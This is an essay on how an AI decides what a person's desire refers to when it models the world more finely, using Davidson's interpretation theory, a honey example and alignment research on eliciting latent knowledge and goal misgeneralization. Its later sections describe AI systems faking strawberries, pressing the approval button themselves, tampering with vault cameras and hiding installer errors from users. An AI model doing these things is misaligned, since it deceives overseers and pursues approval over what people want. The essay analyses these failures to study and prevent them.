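# What a person's desire is about when an AI knows the world in finer detail than the person does

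## How an interpreter decides what a desire is about

People want things under everyday descriptions, such as "honey", "water" or "lower cholesterol", and rarely have a chemical analysis in mind. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for them may have a much more detailed model of the same world, in which the one thing they asked for corresponds to several different things. This usually makes no difference, because those things are found together, but it matters when the system can act in a way that separates them. Philosophers of language, above all the American Donald Davidson (1917–2003), worked on a closely related problem long before such systems existed. Davidson asked how one creature could work out from scratch what another means and believes.

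A person asks an AI to buy some honey. Honey is a folk object, a thing as people ordinarily group and name it. The AI knows about nectar, enzymes and sugar ratios, and it has found two products for sale. Bees made the first, but a processor then removed its taste. The second is a factory syrup that tastes exactly like honey. The AI has to decide whether either one is what the person asked for.

On the deep-cause reading, the desire is for the underlying thing that normally produces the familiar appearances, whether or not the person knows of it. If that thing is whatever bees make from nectar, the tasteless jar counts as honey and the syrup does not. On the surface reading, the desire is for the observable features, whatever produces them, so the syrup counts and the tasteless jar does not. On the conception reading, the desire is for whatever fits the person's own way of thinking of the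 thing. If this person thinks of honey as the sweet, sticky stuff that bees make, neither product counts, because the jar's contents aren't sweet and bees didn't make the syrup.

The conception reading is easy to confuse with merely making the person believe they have honey, which is much worse. A false label on the syrup would create that belief, but the syrup still wouldn't fit the person's conception of honey, which includes being made by bees.

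Suppose an AI has been buying a person honey from a beekeeper, then switches to syrup because it decides the person wanted the taste all along. The AI has re-targeted the desire, meaning that it has changed what it treats as the desire's object while claiming to serve the same desire. Whether the switch is a mistake depends on which reading of the desire is right, and refusing to switch can also be a mistake.

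Ordinary speech doesn't settle what a desire is about. *Two Concepts of Belief* (1999) separates reports of what someone believes, whether she knows it or not, from reports that try to capture how she herself thinks of it. Reports of desire seem to divide in the same way. If someone wants honey but has never heard of nectar, "She wants the stuff bees make from nectar" can be a fair report of what she wants but a poor report of how she thinks of it.

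### Making someone mostly right

Davidson started from a thought experiment he called radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a speaker with no dictionary, no bilingual friend and no detailed knowledge of what the speaker believes or wants. The speaker could even be someone in line at the supermarket (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, explains that this is not enough evidence, because whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she believes and what she takes the sentence to mean. The interpreter observes only that she holds it true, and has to work out both the belief and the meaning.

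The principle of charity makes the problem solvable by adding two assumptions. The interpreter takes the speaker to be mostly right about her surroundings (the principle of correspondence) and largely rational (the principle of coherence). If she holds a sentence true whenever there is honey on the table, and she is mostly right about what is on the table, the sentence probably means that there is honey on the table.

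An interpreter tries to make a person's beliefs come out mostly true, but Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, add that this means true "from the standpoint of the interpreter". This hardly matters when the two have roughly the same picture of the world, but it matters a good deal when one of them knows more. Suppose half the jars in the local shops hold cheap syrup under honey labels, and the person calls the contents of every jar honey. A neighbour who is just as fooled will take "honey" to mean honey and will find the person right each time. An AI with laboratory results has to choose between two meanings. If "honey" means what bees make, the person is wrong about half the jars, but if it means amber stuff with a certain taste, the person is right about all of them. An AI that simply counted true beliefs would pick the second meaning, so its extra knowledge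 would change what the person's thoughts are about, although nothing about the person had changed.

Davidson later answered crude counting by saying that charity should make the speaker as intelligible as possible, which can mean finding her in error (Verheggen 2017, *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*). In an example from Ludwig (2020), *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, someone looks at a hedgehog and says "Lo, a rabbit". Taking his word "rabbit" to mean rabbit has worked well on other days, and he couldn't see the animal's head, so the sensible interpreter keeps that meaning and attributes a mistake. The buyer who trusts a false label has made the same kind of mistake. The buyer also believes that bees made what is in the jar, and would be annoyed to hear otherwise, and the interpreter has to account for this too. I think this is enough to stop the interpreter from concluding, in the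 case of the labels, that the desire is about taste. But it depends on a judgement about which mistakes are understandable, and the interpreter makes that judgement with its own model of the world.

Davidson also imagined an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world except, at first, what the speaker means, and who applies charity like any other interpreter. This interpreter would find that most of the speaker's beliefs agree with its own, and since its own are all true, most of the speaker's are true as well. Davidson used this argument against sceptics who suspect that we might be wrong about nearly everything. Critics objected that it works only if such an interpreter exists; defenders replied that a merely possible one is enough. The dispute doesn't affect the case of the honey buyer, because even if the argument succeeds, it shows that most of the buyer's beliefs are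 true without settling what they are about. An interpreter who knows everything has more candidate objects to choose from than a neighbour has, and so more ways to interpret the same person's beliefs as true.

An interpreter could maximise knowledge instead of truth. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things. In the shop with the false labels, this test seems, if anything, to strengthen the case for the surface reading, because the person can tell by tasting whether a jar has the taste but has no way of telling whether bees were involved.

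All of this concerns belief, but the AI needs to know what a desire is about. Davidson thought the same method worked for desires. He wrote, in a passage Ludwig quotes, that "the objects of your beliefs and values are what cause them", so an interpreter must match up values much as it matches up beliefs. Ludwig reports that philosophers have found this unpersuasive, and he gives a good reason. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so the state of the world is evidence of what they are about. But desires are often for what is missing, as when people ask for honey because they have none. An interpreter therefore has to work out desires indirectly, by first attributing beliefs and then looking for desires that would make the person's behaviour reasonable. On this account, the request gets its object largely from the word "honey" and the beliefs around it, so the AI still has to find out what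 that word is about.

### Triangulation, distance and width

Davidson's mature answer to that question was triangulation, the idea that a thought is about the common cause that two interacting creatures both respond to. The name comes from surveying. In Davidson's image, someone bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but would need a second vantage point to tell its distance.

For example, a child at breakfast with her father might say "honey" whenever a jar of it appears. Her response has many causes, including signals from her eyes and tongue, the light off the jar, the stuff inside, the bees and the flowers. The response alone doesn't determine which of these she is thinking about. Now suppose her father responds to the jar as well, and each of them notices the other's response. According to Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, this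 requires that the child and her father each find the jars similar to one another, and that the father find the child's responses to them similar. If we trace the causes of both responses outwards, we first pass causes of only one response, such as the signals from the child's tongue, and then reach the honey, where the causes meet. So the child is thinking about the honey.

Davidson admitted that the cause of a solitary creature's thought is "doubly indeterminate", a phrase Verheggen (2019) quotes in *Donald Davidson*. The first ambiguity is distance, or how far along the causal chain the object of the thought lies. Verheggen describes a range from nerve endings back to the big bang. The second is width, or which aspect of the cause, at a given point in the chain, the thought is about. When a rabbit runs past and someone speaks, the cause might be the rabbit, its fur, its speed or its loveliness.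 Davidson thought that creatures without language could settle distance by interacting, as two lionesses do when they stalk the same gazelle, but that they would have to talk to settle width.

The deep-cause reading of a desire for honey can involve either ambiguity, depending on what makes something honey. If it must be made by bees, the desire is partly about something at the hive, which is further back in the causal chain than the jar. If it only needs the right sugars, the desire is still about what is in the jar, but about a different aspect of it.

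Adding a second person may not narrow the shared causes of a response to one. Ludwig gives the example of two people who watch the television news and exclaim at the same moment. Their exclamations share many causes, including the screen, the signal, the studio, and the events being reported. Davidson once suggested choosing the nearest shared cause, but Ludwig points out in the 2020 article that this would make the viewers' thoughts about the light in front of the screen. Verheggen defends triangulation, but she agrees that adding people is not enough to determine which aspect of the cause they are responding to. As long as they respond passively, she argues, an observer can describe what looks like the same response as a response to any of several aspects.

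Montminy raises the difficulty for the causes closest to the speaker, the stimulation of the senses. He imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone since birth and says "banana" when a banana turns up. We could list every pattern of stimulation, by sight, smell, touch or taste, that would prompt him to say it. This long disjunctive list fits his behaviour even better than bananas do, because the patterns bring about the word more reliably. Montminy makes this point about what causes the word and leaves room for a different account of what it means. It should still worry anyone who builds a system that identifies the object of a desire with the best predictor of the person's reaction. The taste of honey, for example, predicts "mm, honey" better than the bees do. Such a system would drift towards treating desires as being about what reaches the senses, without anyone having decided that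 this was what people wanted.

An interpreter can try to settle width by comparing cases. Ludwig describes this as an application of Mill's methods, John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes. The interpreter looks for what is present whenever the response occurs and absent when it doesn't. The child says "honey" to both clear and cloudy jars, so she isn't responding to clarity. She doesn't say it to jam, so she isn't responding to sweetness alone. This method works only if the cases differ in the relevant ways. If the taste of honey and its origin in bees have always occurred together, comparing past jars can't show which of the two she is responding to.

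Mill's methods also need a list of aspects to compare, and the causal facts alone don't provide one. In his earlier paper, Ludwig notes that nothing in those facts rules out a gerrymandered category, "A or B or C", as what a creature is responding to. People can still interpret one another because they find the same things alike. Ludwig regards this as an empirical assumption that is well grounded for members of one species but not guaranteed to hold beyond it.

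Verheggen holds that speakers can fix which aspects their words are about through conversation, though not through passive comparison. They do this by disagreeing about particular cases and settling some of the disagreements together. Ludwig replies with another island example. Robin, an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary person, comes into existence there by chance. Suppose her behaviour on her own fits two schemes of interpretation, the natural one and a radically different rival. A second duplicate, Friday, then appears on the far shore, and his behaviour fits a corresponding pair. When the two meet and argue over a blackberry bush, the natural schemes for interpreting them fit together. The rival schemes should fit together as well, so the conversation has not ruled them out.

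Ludwig concedes that in practice nobody could produce a rival scheme for a whole language, which makes the argument seem a little abstract. The honey example is much more concrete, because "what bees make" and "what tastes like this" are rival schemes for a single word, and anyone can state them in a sentence. The father and the child may agree about every jar they ever open even if one means the first and the other means the second. Talking helps once they discuss the tasteless jar or the syrup, but until then their agreement is compatible with either scheme.

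### When one party has the finer model

If the father is replaced by an AI that sorts jars into forty kinds by flower, enzyme activity and sugar ratio, the AI and the person differ in grain, meaning how finely their models divide the world into separate variables or kinds. One of Montminy's similarities is then missing, because the AI does not find the jars alike at its own grain. To triangulate with the person, it has to group its forty kinds back together, which it can do by origin or by taste. Both methods put all the familiar jars in one group, but they differ on the two odd products.

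John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes the general difficulty in terms of latent variables, which a model infers from observations but does not observe directly. On his account, human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world, and a different model may have no matching variable.

Ludwig remarks that human concepts form a richer structure than a dog's, so there are many adequate ways of mapping ours onto the dog's, just as there are many adequate temperature scales, each with its own zero and unit. The AI can't choose just any mapping of a person's concepts, though, because two mappings of "honey" can agree about every jar so far and disagree about which one to buy. Temperature scales don't have this problem, since Celsius and Fahrenheit agree about every temperature, including future ones. Unlike a dog, a person can also be asked what they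 mean.

An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing is not wholly alien. It has presumably learned how people group things, which gives some support to Ludwig's assumption of shared similarities. But it has learned only how people group the jars they have encountered, and it may not be able to learn from human practice how to group jars that nobody has encountered.

In *Belief and Meaning*, the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami offers a rule for choosing among the mappings. External causes fix the content of a thought only as the agent conceives them, which is the philosophical form of the conception reading. Bilgrami accepts that things outside the mind help constitute what a person thinks, but he makes content local and contextual and gives the wider society no role in it. An interpreter may look for the external cause that prompts a person to say "honey", but must pick and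 describe that cause in a way that fits the other beliefs it has already found in the person. Every jar that ever prompted the word contained some ratio of fructose to glucose, but someone who has never heard of fructose does not want that ratio merely by wanting honey.

An argument from Verheggen supports the same view. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, the first as it appears in the evening and the second as it appears in the morning. An interpreter who treated the names as interchangeable because they refer to the same planet could not explain why a speaker was thrilled to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Verheggen concludes that the interpreter must pick things out in a way that reflects how the speaker thinks about them. The same reasoning applies to honey. If the person learns that their usual honey came out of a factory, they may be appalled. An AI that had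 decided the desire was about taste couldn't explain that reaction, and one that had decided it was about the bees' product alone couldn't explain why the person complains when the tasteless jar arrives.

The constraint has two weak points. First, it is unclear which beliefs belong to a conception. The belief that rabbits have four legs may be central to what a speaker means by "rabbit", and the belief that they make a delicious dinner probably isn't. But Verheggen reports that Davidson saw no principled line between the two kinds of belief, and thought people were only more reluctant to give up the central ones. It is similarly unclear whether "bees make it" or "it's good in tea" is central to a person's conception of honey. Second, a person who has never imagined honey without its taste may have no view about such honey, and then their conception can't decide between the readings.

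People often want their conceptions corrected. *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* describes how we habitually read present conceptual developments back into the thoughts of our past selves and our ancestors. A buyer who learns what was in the jar will probably say that it was never honey, not that they used to mean something else by the word. This looks like evidence for the deep-cause reading. But the same work explains that outside factors matter to what we mean because we implicitly take them to matter. One way we do this is through deference, a speaker's willingness to let better-informed people settle what their word applies to. If that explanation is right, the deep-cause reading is correct for a person only where their own way of thinking allows it, which makes it a special case of the conception reading. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth argument, on which the hidden make-up of a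 liquid settles what "water" refers to, is an argument against this.

### The choice as a calculation

An AI that cannot decide between the readings still has to buy something, and a small formal statement shows what it can do in the meantime. Let $X$ be the folk variable, here whether the person gets honey, and let $u(X)$ be the person's utility over it. Let $m$ stand for a state in the AI's finer model, which records what the bees did, which sugars are in the jar and how the stuff tastes. A reading $r$ is then a function $f_r$ from $m$ to $X$, a rule for when a detailed state counts as having honey. Write $p_r$ for the AI's credence in reading $r$, $P(m \mid a)$ for the probability of state $m$ after action $a$, and $c(a)$ for whatever the action costs the person. The AI chooses the action with the highest value of

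$$EV(a) = \sum_r p_r \sum_m P(m \mid a)\, u(f_r(m)) \; - \; c(a).$$

Apart from the sum over readings, this is ordinary decision theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Ludwig argues that Davidson understood rational choice in much the same way.

Where do the credences come from? Past choices are the natural place to look, and under one condition they are no help at all. Suppose the functions $f_r$ all agree on every state that any past option could have led to, including the options the person turned down. Then $u(f_r(m))$ is the same on every reading, and every reading gives the person's record of choices $D$ the same probability. Bayes' rule does the rest. For any two readings $r$ and $s$,

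$$\frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(s \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(D \mid s)} \cdot \frac{p_r}{p_s} = \frac{p_r}{p_s}.$$

After a thousand purchases, the AI is exactly as uncertain as it was before the first. This is the same limit that Mill's methods have, expressed formally.

Real records of choices are less informative than the condition suggests, because people choose based on what they believe is in the jar. If someone bought syrup falsely labelled as honey, the deep-cause and surface functions differ on that purchase, but it is no evidence for the surface reading because the buyer thought the syrup was honey. A past choice separates two readings only if they differ over it and the person knew about the difference. The AI has to base its credences mostly on other evidence, such as how the person talks about honey and what has made them complain.

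We can put invented numbers on the honey case. Having honey is worth 10 to the person and not having it is worth 0. The two odd products are so cheap that we can ignore their price. Ordinary honey, which comes from bees and has the usual taste, costs more, so its value is 2 lower. The AI's credences are 0.5 in the deep-cause reading, 0.3 in the surface reading and 0.2 in the conception reading.

| Option | Deep-cause (0.5) | Surface (0.3) | Conception (0.2) | Expected value |
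|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee-made honey without taste | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Syrup with the same taste | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary honey at a higher price | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An AI that acted only on the most likely reading would choose the tasteless jar, worth 5, over ordinary honey. To justify that choice, it would need a credence above 0.8 in the deep-cause reading.

If the shop has run out of ordinary honey, the best purchase the AI can make without asking is worth 5. Suppose the AI can ask first and get an accurate answer, but the interruption subtracts 1 from the value of the result. If the person wants what bees make, the AI buys the tasteless jar, worth 10. If the person wants the taste, it buys the syrup, also worth 10. If the person wants both together, it buys nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7, and it would remain worthwhile as long as the interruption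 subtracted less than 3.

With ordinary honey back in stock, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 8.6, which is only slightly better than buying the ordinary jar without asking. If the interruption subtracted 2 instead of 1, the AI should buy the ordinary jar without asking. When one option is good on every reading of the desire, the AI has much less need to decide between the readings.

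The table simplifies by treating honey as all or nothing. A person might give the tasteless jar a 3 because it would do for baking, and a graded $X$ can handle that. A harder problem is that assigning credences assumes one reading is already correct and the question uncovers it. Davidson's own view makes this doubtful. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* opens with a passage in which Davidson insists that triangulation is more than one person grasping a meaning that was already there. It is a performance that "bestows a content on language". If so, someone who has never thought about tasteless honey may partly make up their mind while answering, and the way the AI asks can affect the result. Asking "You mainly want it for the taste, don't you?" will lead many people to accept syrup. That also re-targets their desire, even though they have apparently agreed to it.

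Verheggen asks what makes an interpreter who projects her own meanings onto a speaker think she got the speaker's meanings right. The same question applies to an AI that uses its own finer categories to ask a person what they want. The AI does better to describe the two jars in words the person already uses (bees made this one, but it has no taste; that one tastes of honey, but bees didn't make it) and to make clear that the person can turn down both.

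## A strawberry on a pedestal: the object or whatever makes people approve

The honey buyer's AI had to choose between things in jars and things at hives. An AI that learns from people's reactions has more candidates for what a person wants, because the reactions are part of the same causal chain as the thing that prompts them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, worked through an example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays.

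The AI's task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To train it, one person places objects on the pedestal, and a second person watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The causal chain runs from the farm to the strawberry, its placement on the pedestal, the viewer seeing it, her judging it to be a strawberry, and her pressing the button. After training, the AI can supply its own objects. It might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the viewer, or a small robot that sprouts legs, runs over to her and presses the button.

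The candidate concepts lie at different points along the causal chain. A concept can also lie too far back. For example, "things that come from strawberry farms" fits the training scenes, but it would let the AI deliver an empty basket from a farm.

The plastic strawberry satisfies the surface reading because it has every feature the viewer can observe from her seat. It fails the deep-cause reading because no plant grew it, and the conception reading because she thinks of a strawberry as a fruit that someone could eat. The surface reading was fairly plausible for honey, which people mostly buy for its taste. But here the features are only those visible across a room, and few people want a strawberry for those alone. A photographer might, but then a plastic one would also fit the photographer's idea of what the job needs. The robot satisfies none of the three readings, because it produces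 only the sign of approval.

### Why the button press predicts best

An AI that looks for the concept that best fits its training labels will tend to settle on the wrong one, the button press instead of the strawberry. Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes, and in eight of them the viewer mistook a wax fruit for a strawberry. In another, to use Yudkowsky's example, she slipped on a banana peel and hit the button while a scarf was on the pedestal. The concept "strawberry on the pedestal" then matches 991 labels. "Whatever the viewer takes for a strawberry" matches 999, all but the scarf, and "whatever presses the button" matches all 1,000.

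The result doesn't depend on these invented numbers. Let $S$ be whether a strawberry is there, $J$ the viewer's judgement and $B$ the button press, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the strawberry affects the button only through the judgement, a standard theorem of information theory gives

$$I(S;B) \le I(J;B) \le I(B;B).$$

A concept further along the chain reflects everything earlier that made a difference, plus any mistakes made on the way. It therefore predicts the labels at least as well as an earlier concept does, and better once somebody makes a mistake.

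Learning systems usually favour simple concepts as well as accurate ones, which offers some protection at first. Listing which nine of the 1,000 scenes are exceptions takes about 71 bits, far less than a description of human psychology. So an AI that knows little about people may do best with the concept of a strawberry and a short list of exceptions. But an AI that already has a detailed model of the viewer, acquired for other purposes, can reuse that model instead of building a new description, so the strawberry concept is no longer simpler. Arbital warns that the trouble may appear only after the AI passes some threshold of understanding. The target of the desire would then change even though nobody had changed their mind about strawberries.

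Real tests on new cases favour the wrong concept, because every result comes through the feedback channel whose role is in question. If the AI puts out the plastic strawberry to learn whether such things count, the viewer presses the button, and the result is "yes". To test whether the viewer's judgement matters or only the button, the AI can press the button itself while she sees no strawberry. The scene gets a positive label, which is evidence that only the button matters. Adding a third person with an override switch doesn't help much, because the AI can model and fool that person too.

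Montminy's Crusoe and his bananas raised a similar worry, but the strawberry case is worse because the AI can manufacture the stimulation.

### Copying past successes, or asking

One remedy is conservatism, in which the AI achieves the goal in ways as similar as possible to the cases that people labelled as successes. If the strawberries in training all came from one supermarket, the AI buys the same brand from the same shop. This resembles buying ordinary honey instead of either odd product. The AI gets a real strawberry without first deciding which concept is right. However, it can't do much that nobody has done before, and it can't get a strawberry when the shop is closed. Like Mill's methods, conservatism depends on which aspects the AI compares. If it compares only colour, shape and shop, a plastic strawberry from the same supermarket matches the earlier purchases.

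The other remedy is to have the AI notice the ambiguity and ask whether people meant strawberries or things that make people think they are strawberries. Yudkowsky adds that the AI should ask in words, or describe a hypothetical case in detail from several sides, rather than try out a real example. People can reject a plastic object if they are told that it is plastic and will fool them, but not if they only see it. He objects that some ways of asking stop working when the AI is capable enough, because its experiment interferes with the feedback that was supposed to answer the question.

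He also considers a rule that the learned concept may not depend on the AI's model of the viewer. The AI might then find a property of the object on the pedestal so complicated that it amounts to a model of what fools her. He thinks this problem may still be manageable, for instance by capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it. He also suggests that if the AI's causal model is coarse enough, its description of a fruit may not be detailed enough to contain a theory of the viewer.

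### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a more exact version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions are too complicated for anyone to understand, and they may work by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

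The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show. So the proposal is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only for easy cases, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer the hard ones truthfully.

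Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy cases. They picture both the predictor's model and the human's as Bayes nets, diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The direct translator works out the human's variable from the predictor's variables. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from seeing only the footage and the actions. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault after a plan has fooled the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

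If the people who label the easy cases never make a mistake, the two reporters get identical scores on the data. If they do make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. The strawberry argument has the same structure, with the viewer's judgement in place of the human simulator's answer.

A penalty on complexity can select the simulator over the translator, even though the translator needs only a definition of each human concept and the simulator needs the whole human model. The length of the simulator's description depends only on how complicated people are, while the translator's depends on how far the AI's model is from theirs. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room, and the predictor's model is refined from solid bodies to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. Each step adds another layer between the model's variables and "a person".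 At some point the translation becomes longer than a description of human reasoning, which is all the simulator needs.

Penalising computing time has a similar problem, but Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They also try to control distance directly by penalising reporters that rely on variables late in the predictor's calculation. This fails if a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and later steals the diamond only if he can do so unseen. The tampering determines what people will believe before the robber decides whether to steal the diamond, so the penalty favours a reporter that predicts the belief.

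The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another strategy, which uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might be responding to some other difference between the two worlds, so its answers could differ without being correct.

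### Could a general method find the translator?

Some alignment researchers doubt that any general method could do this job, which is called automated ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a model uses. The researchers' argument starts from a specification that looks modest. Given a suitable predictor and a set of easy cases that people have answered correctly, the method must produce a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and that outputs "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

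That new answer must be correct, so people can add the case to the easy set and run the method again with a new predictor. If suitable predictors keep turning up, the process stops only when the reporter answers every case correctly. Yet some cases are so strange that extending a concept to them depends on what people care about. Suppose surgery turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy at first but would starve, because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The original data contained only plain factual answers, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned that mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

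Critics reply that the reporter doesn't need to answer every case. It could label the strange ones "ambiguous", and the AI could stick to plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. They add that the argument begins with questions that have definite answers and ends with questions that don't, and that nobody should expect suitable predictors for the second kind. Defenders answer that deciding which cases to call ambiguous already requires knowing what people value. For example, someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would ask only whether the dog is healthy, and wouldn't think to mark the case as strange.

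The critics seem right that this doesn't prove impossibility, and the argument's proponents don't claim it does. But the dog shows that a reporter can avoid the human simulator's mistake and still face a second problem. It must decide when "healthy" still applies, which the AI's physics doesn't determine.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed experimentally that training can leave open what an agent's goal is about. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels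 with the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct, but an agent would have earned the same reward by running to the right. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins at varied positions in only the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

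Even "ran to the right" was only one possible account of what the agent had learned. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how promising each situation was. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The same training had led the critic to value the wall and the actor to move right.

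These were small networks trained on a single game, so we can infer little about current general-purpose systems from their failure rates. But the reason for the failure carries over. The training rewards, like the honey buyer's past purchases, couldn't distinguish between the candidates, so something else about the learner determined which goal it acquired.

### Producing the rivals and asking a person to choose

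If the data fit several concepts, a system can try to learn them all and then find out which one people meant. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates its method, DivDis, with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort these by animal and another by background, and both would label every training picture correctly. A single labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which classifier people meant.

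DivDis trains one network with several output heads, each a candidate classifier $f_i$, to minimise

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term makes every head fit the labelled data. The second penalises mutual information between the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabelled pictures, so that one head's answers are little help in predicting another's. The third stops a head from giving the same answer to everything, and the $\lambda$s set the weights. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't be enough, because a head could then give the opposite of another head's answers while relying on the same feature. After training, the system requests labels for the pictures the heads disagree on most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

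Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds always over land. On the combination of bird and background where each method did worst, DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy, while two independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Choosing between those networks with extra labels raised this only to 36.0%, apparently because both had learned to rely on the background and neither was a good choice. Asking a person helps only if the right concept is among the options. DivDis did worse on a standard test with celebrity photographs, reaching 55.0%, while a rival method that used more informative labels for tuning reached 81.1%.

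Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to the coin game. Their agent looked at 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate reward functions. One in effect rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two without asking.

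| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, ignoring the coin | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Coin reward, after a person chose it | 71.7% |

The prudent agent acts in line with the expected-value calculation for honey when the readings have equal credence, and it gains about six points over standard training. One answer from a person adds about six more. Armstrong and colleagues claim in their subtitle to have solved the problem, which is too strong for an agent that misses more than a quarter of the coins. They also used a proprietary algorithm, and two of them worked for the company that owns it, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

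Both methods assume that the person's answer is about the right thing. A label on a picture of a cow is reliable because nobody has built a fake cow to fool the labeller. But if one head had learned "strawberry" and another "whatever makes the viewer press the button", asking for labels on real examples would always select the second. DivDis can avoid this by showing the person which region of an image each head relies on. Lee and colleagues did this with test images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. One head used the digit and the other the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose correctly after seeing one image, without labelling any new ones. This is closer to Yudkowsky's advice, because the person judges the concept itself instead of its effect on them.

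### When the person sees only part of the situation

Companies train many AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the people can't see everything the system did. Let $s$ be a full course of events and $G(s)$ its true value to the person. Let $O(s)$ be the part of it that the person observes, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ the person's belief, given those observations, that $s'$ is what happened. Standard training then teaches the system to maximise

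$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Suppose a real strawberry is worth 10 to the viewer and a plastic one is worth 0. They look the same, and whichever she sees, she is 95% confident that it is real. Under this formula, both score 9.5. The training signal therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer the real strawberry, and any small saving will lead it to choose the plastic one.

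Lang and colleagues proved that when training of this kind produces a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes people overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value to keep people from underestimating its results. The theorem assumes that what the person observes is fully determined by what happened, and that people usually prefer whatever looks better to them.

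In the examples, an assistant installs software while a person reads the log. If the person puts too much trust in a log without errors, the assistant learns to hide error messages. It learns to print long reports that the person would rather not read if the person is too suspicious of a silent log. This second fault, called overjustification, involves no falsehood, but the assistant is still aiming at approval. A strawberry AI with this fault would deliver a real strawberry but put too much effort into proving that it was real.

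Suppose the AI knows exactly what the person can see and believes, and corrects for it. In simulations of four settings, this correction led to the best policy in three, while standard training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory says that the feedback in that setting didn't determine the person's values. The same can happen with the strawberry. If the AI knows the viewer is 95% confident that the strawberry is real, it can work out that what she sees is worth 9.5 to her on average. That fits a value of 10 for real and 0 for plastic, but also 9 for real and 19 for plastic. Her feedback would be the same in both cases, though in the second the AI should give her plastic.

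More feedback from the same point of view won't distinguish these possibilities. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people question the AI about the features that matter to them, but they note that this requires translating the AI's ontology into a human one. This is the same problem as finding the direct translator in the vault example.

### The choice that remains among real strawberries

The pedestal case gives a strong reason not to treat approval as the object of a desire. People's reactions are still evidence of what they want, often the best the AI has, and an AI that ignored the button would not know what to fetch. But the AI makes a mistake if it pursues those reactions instead of what people want.

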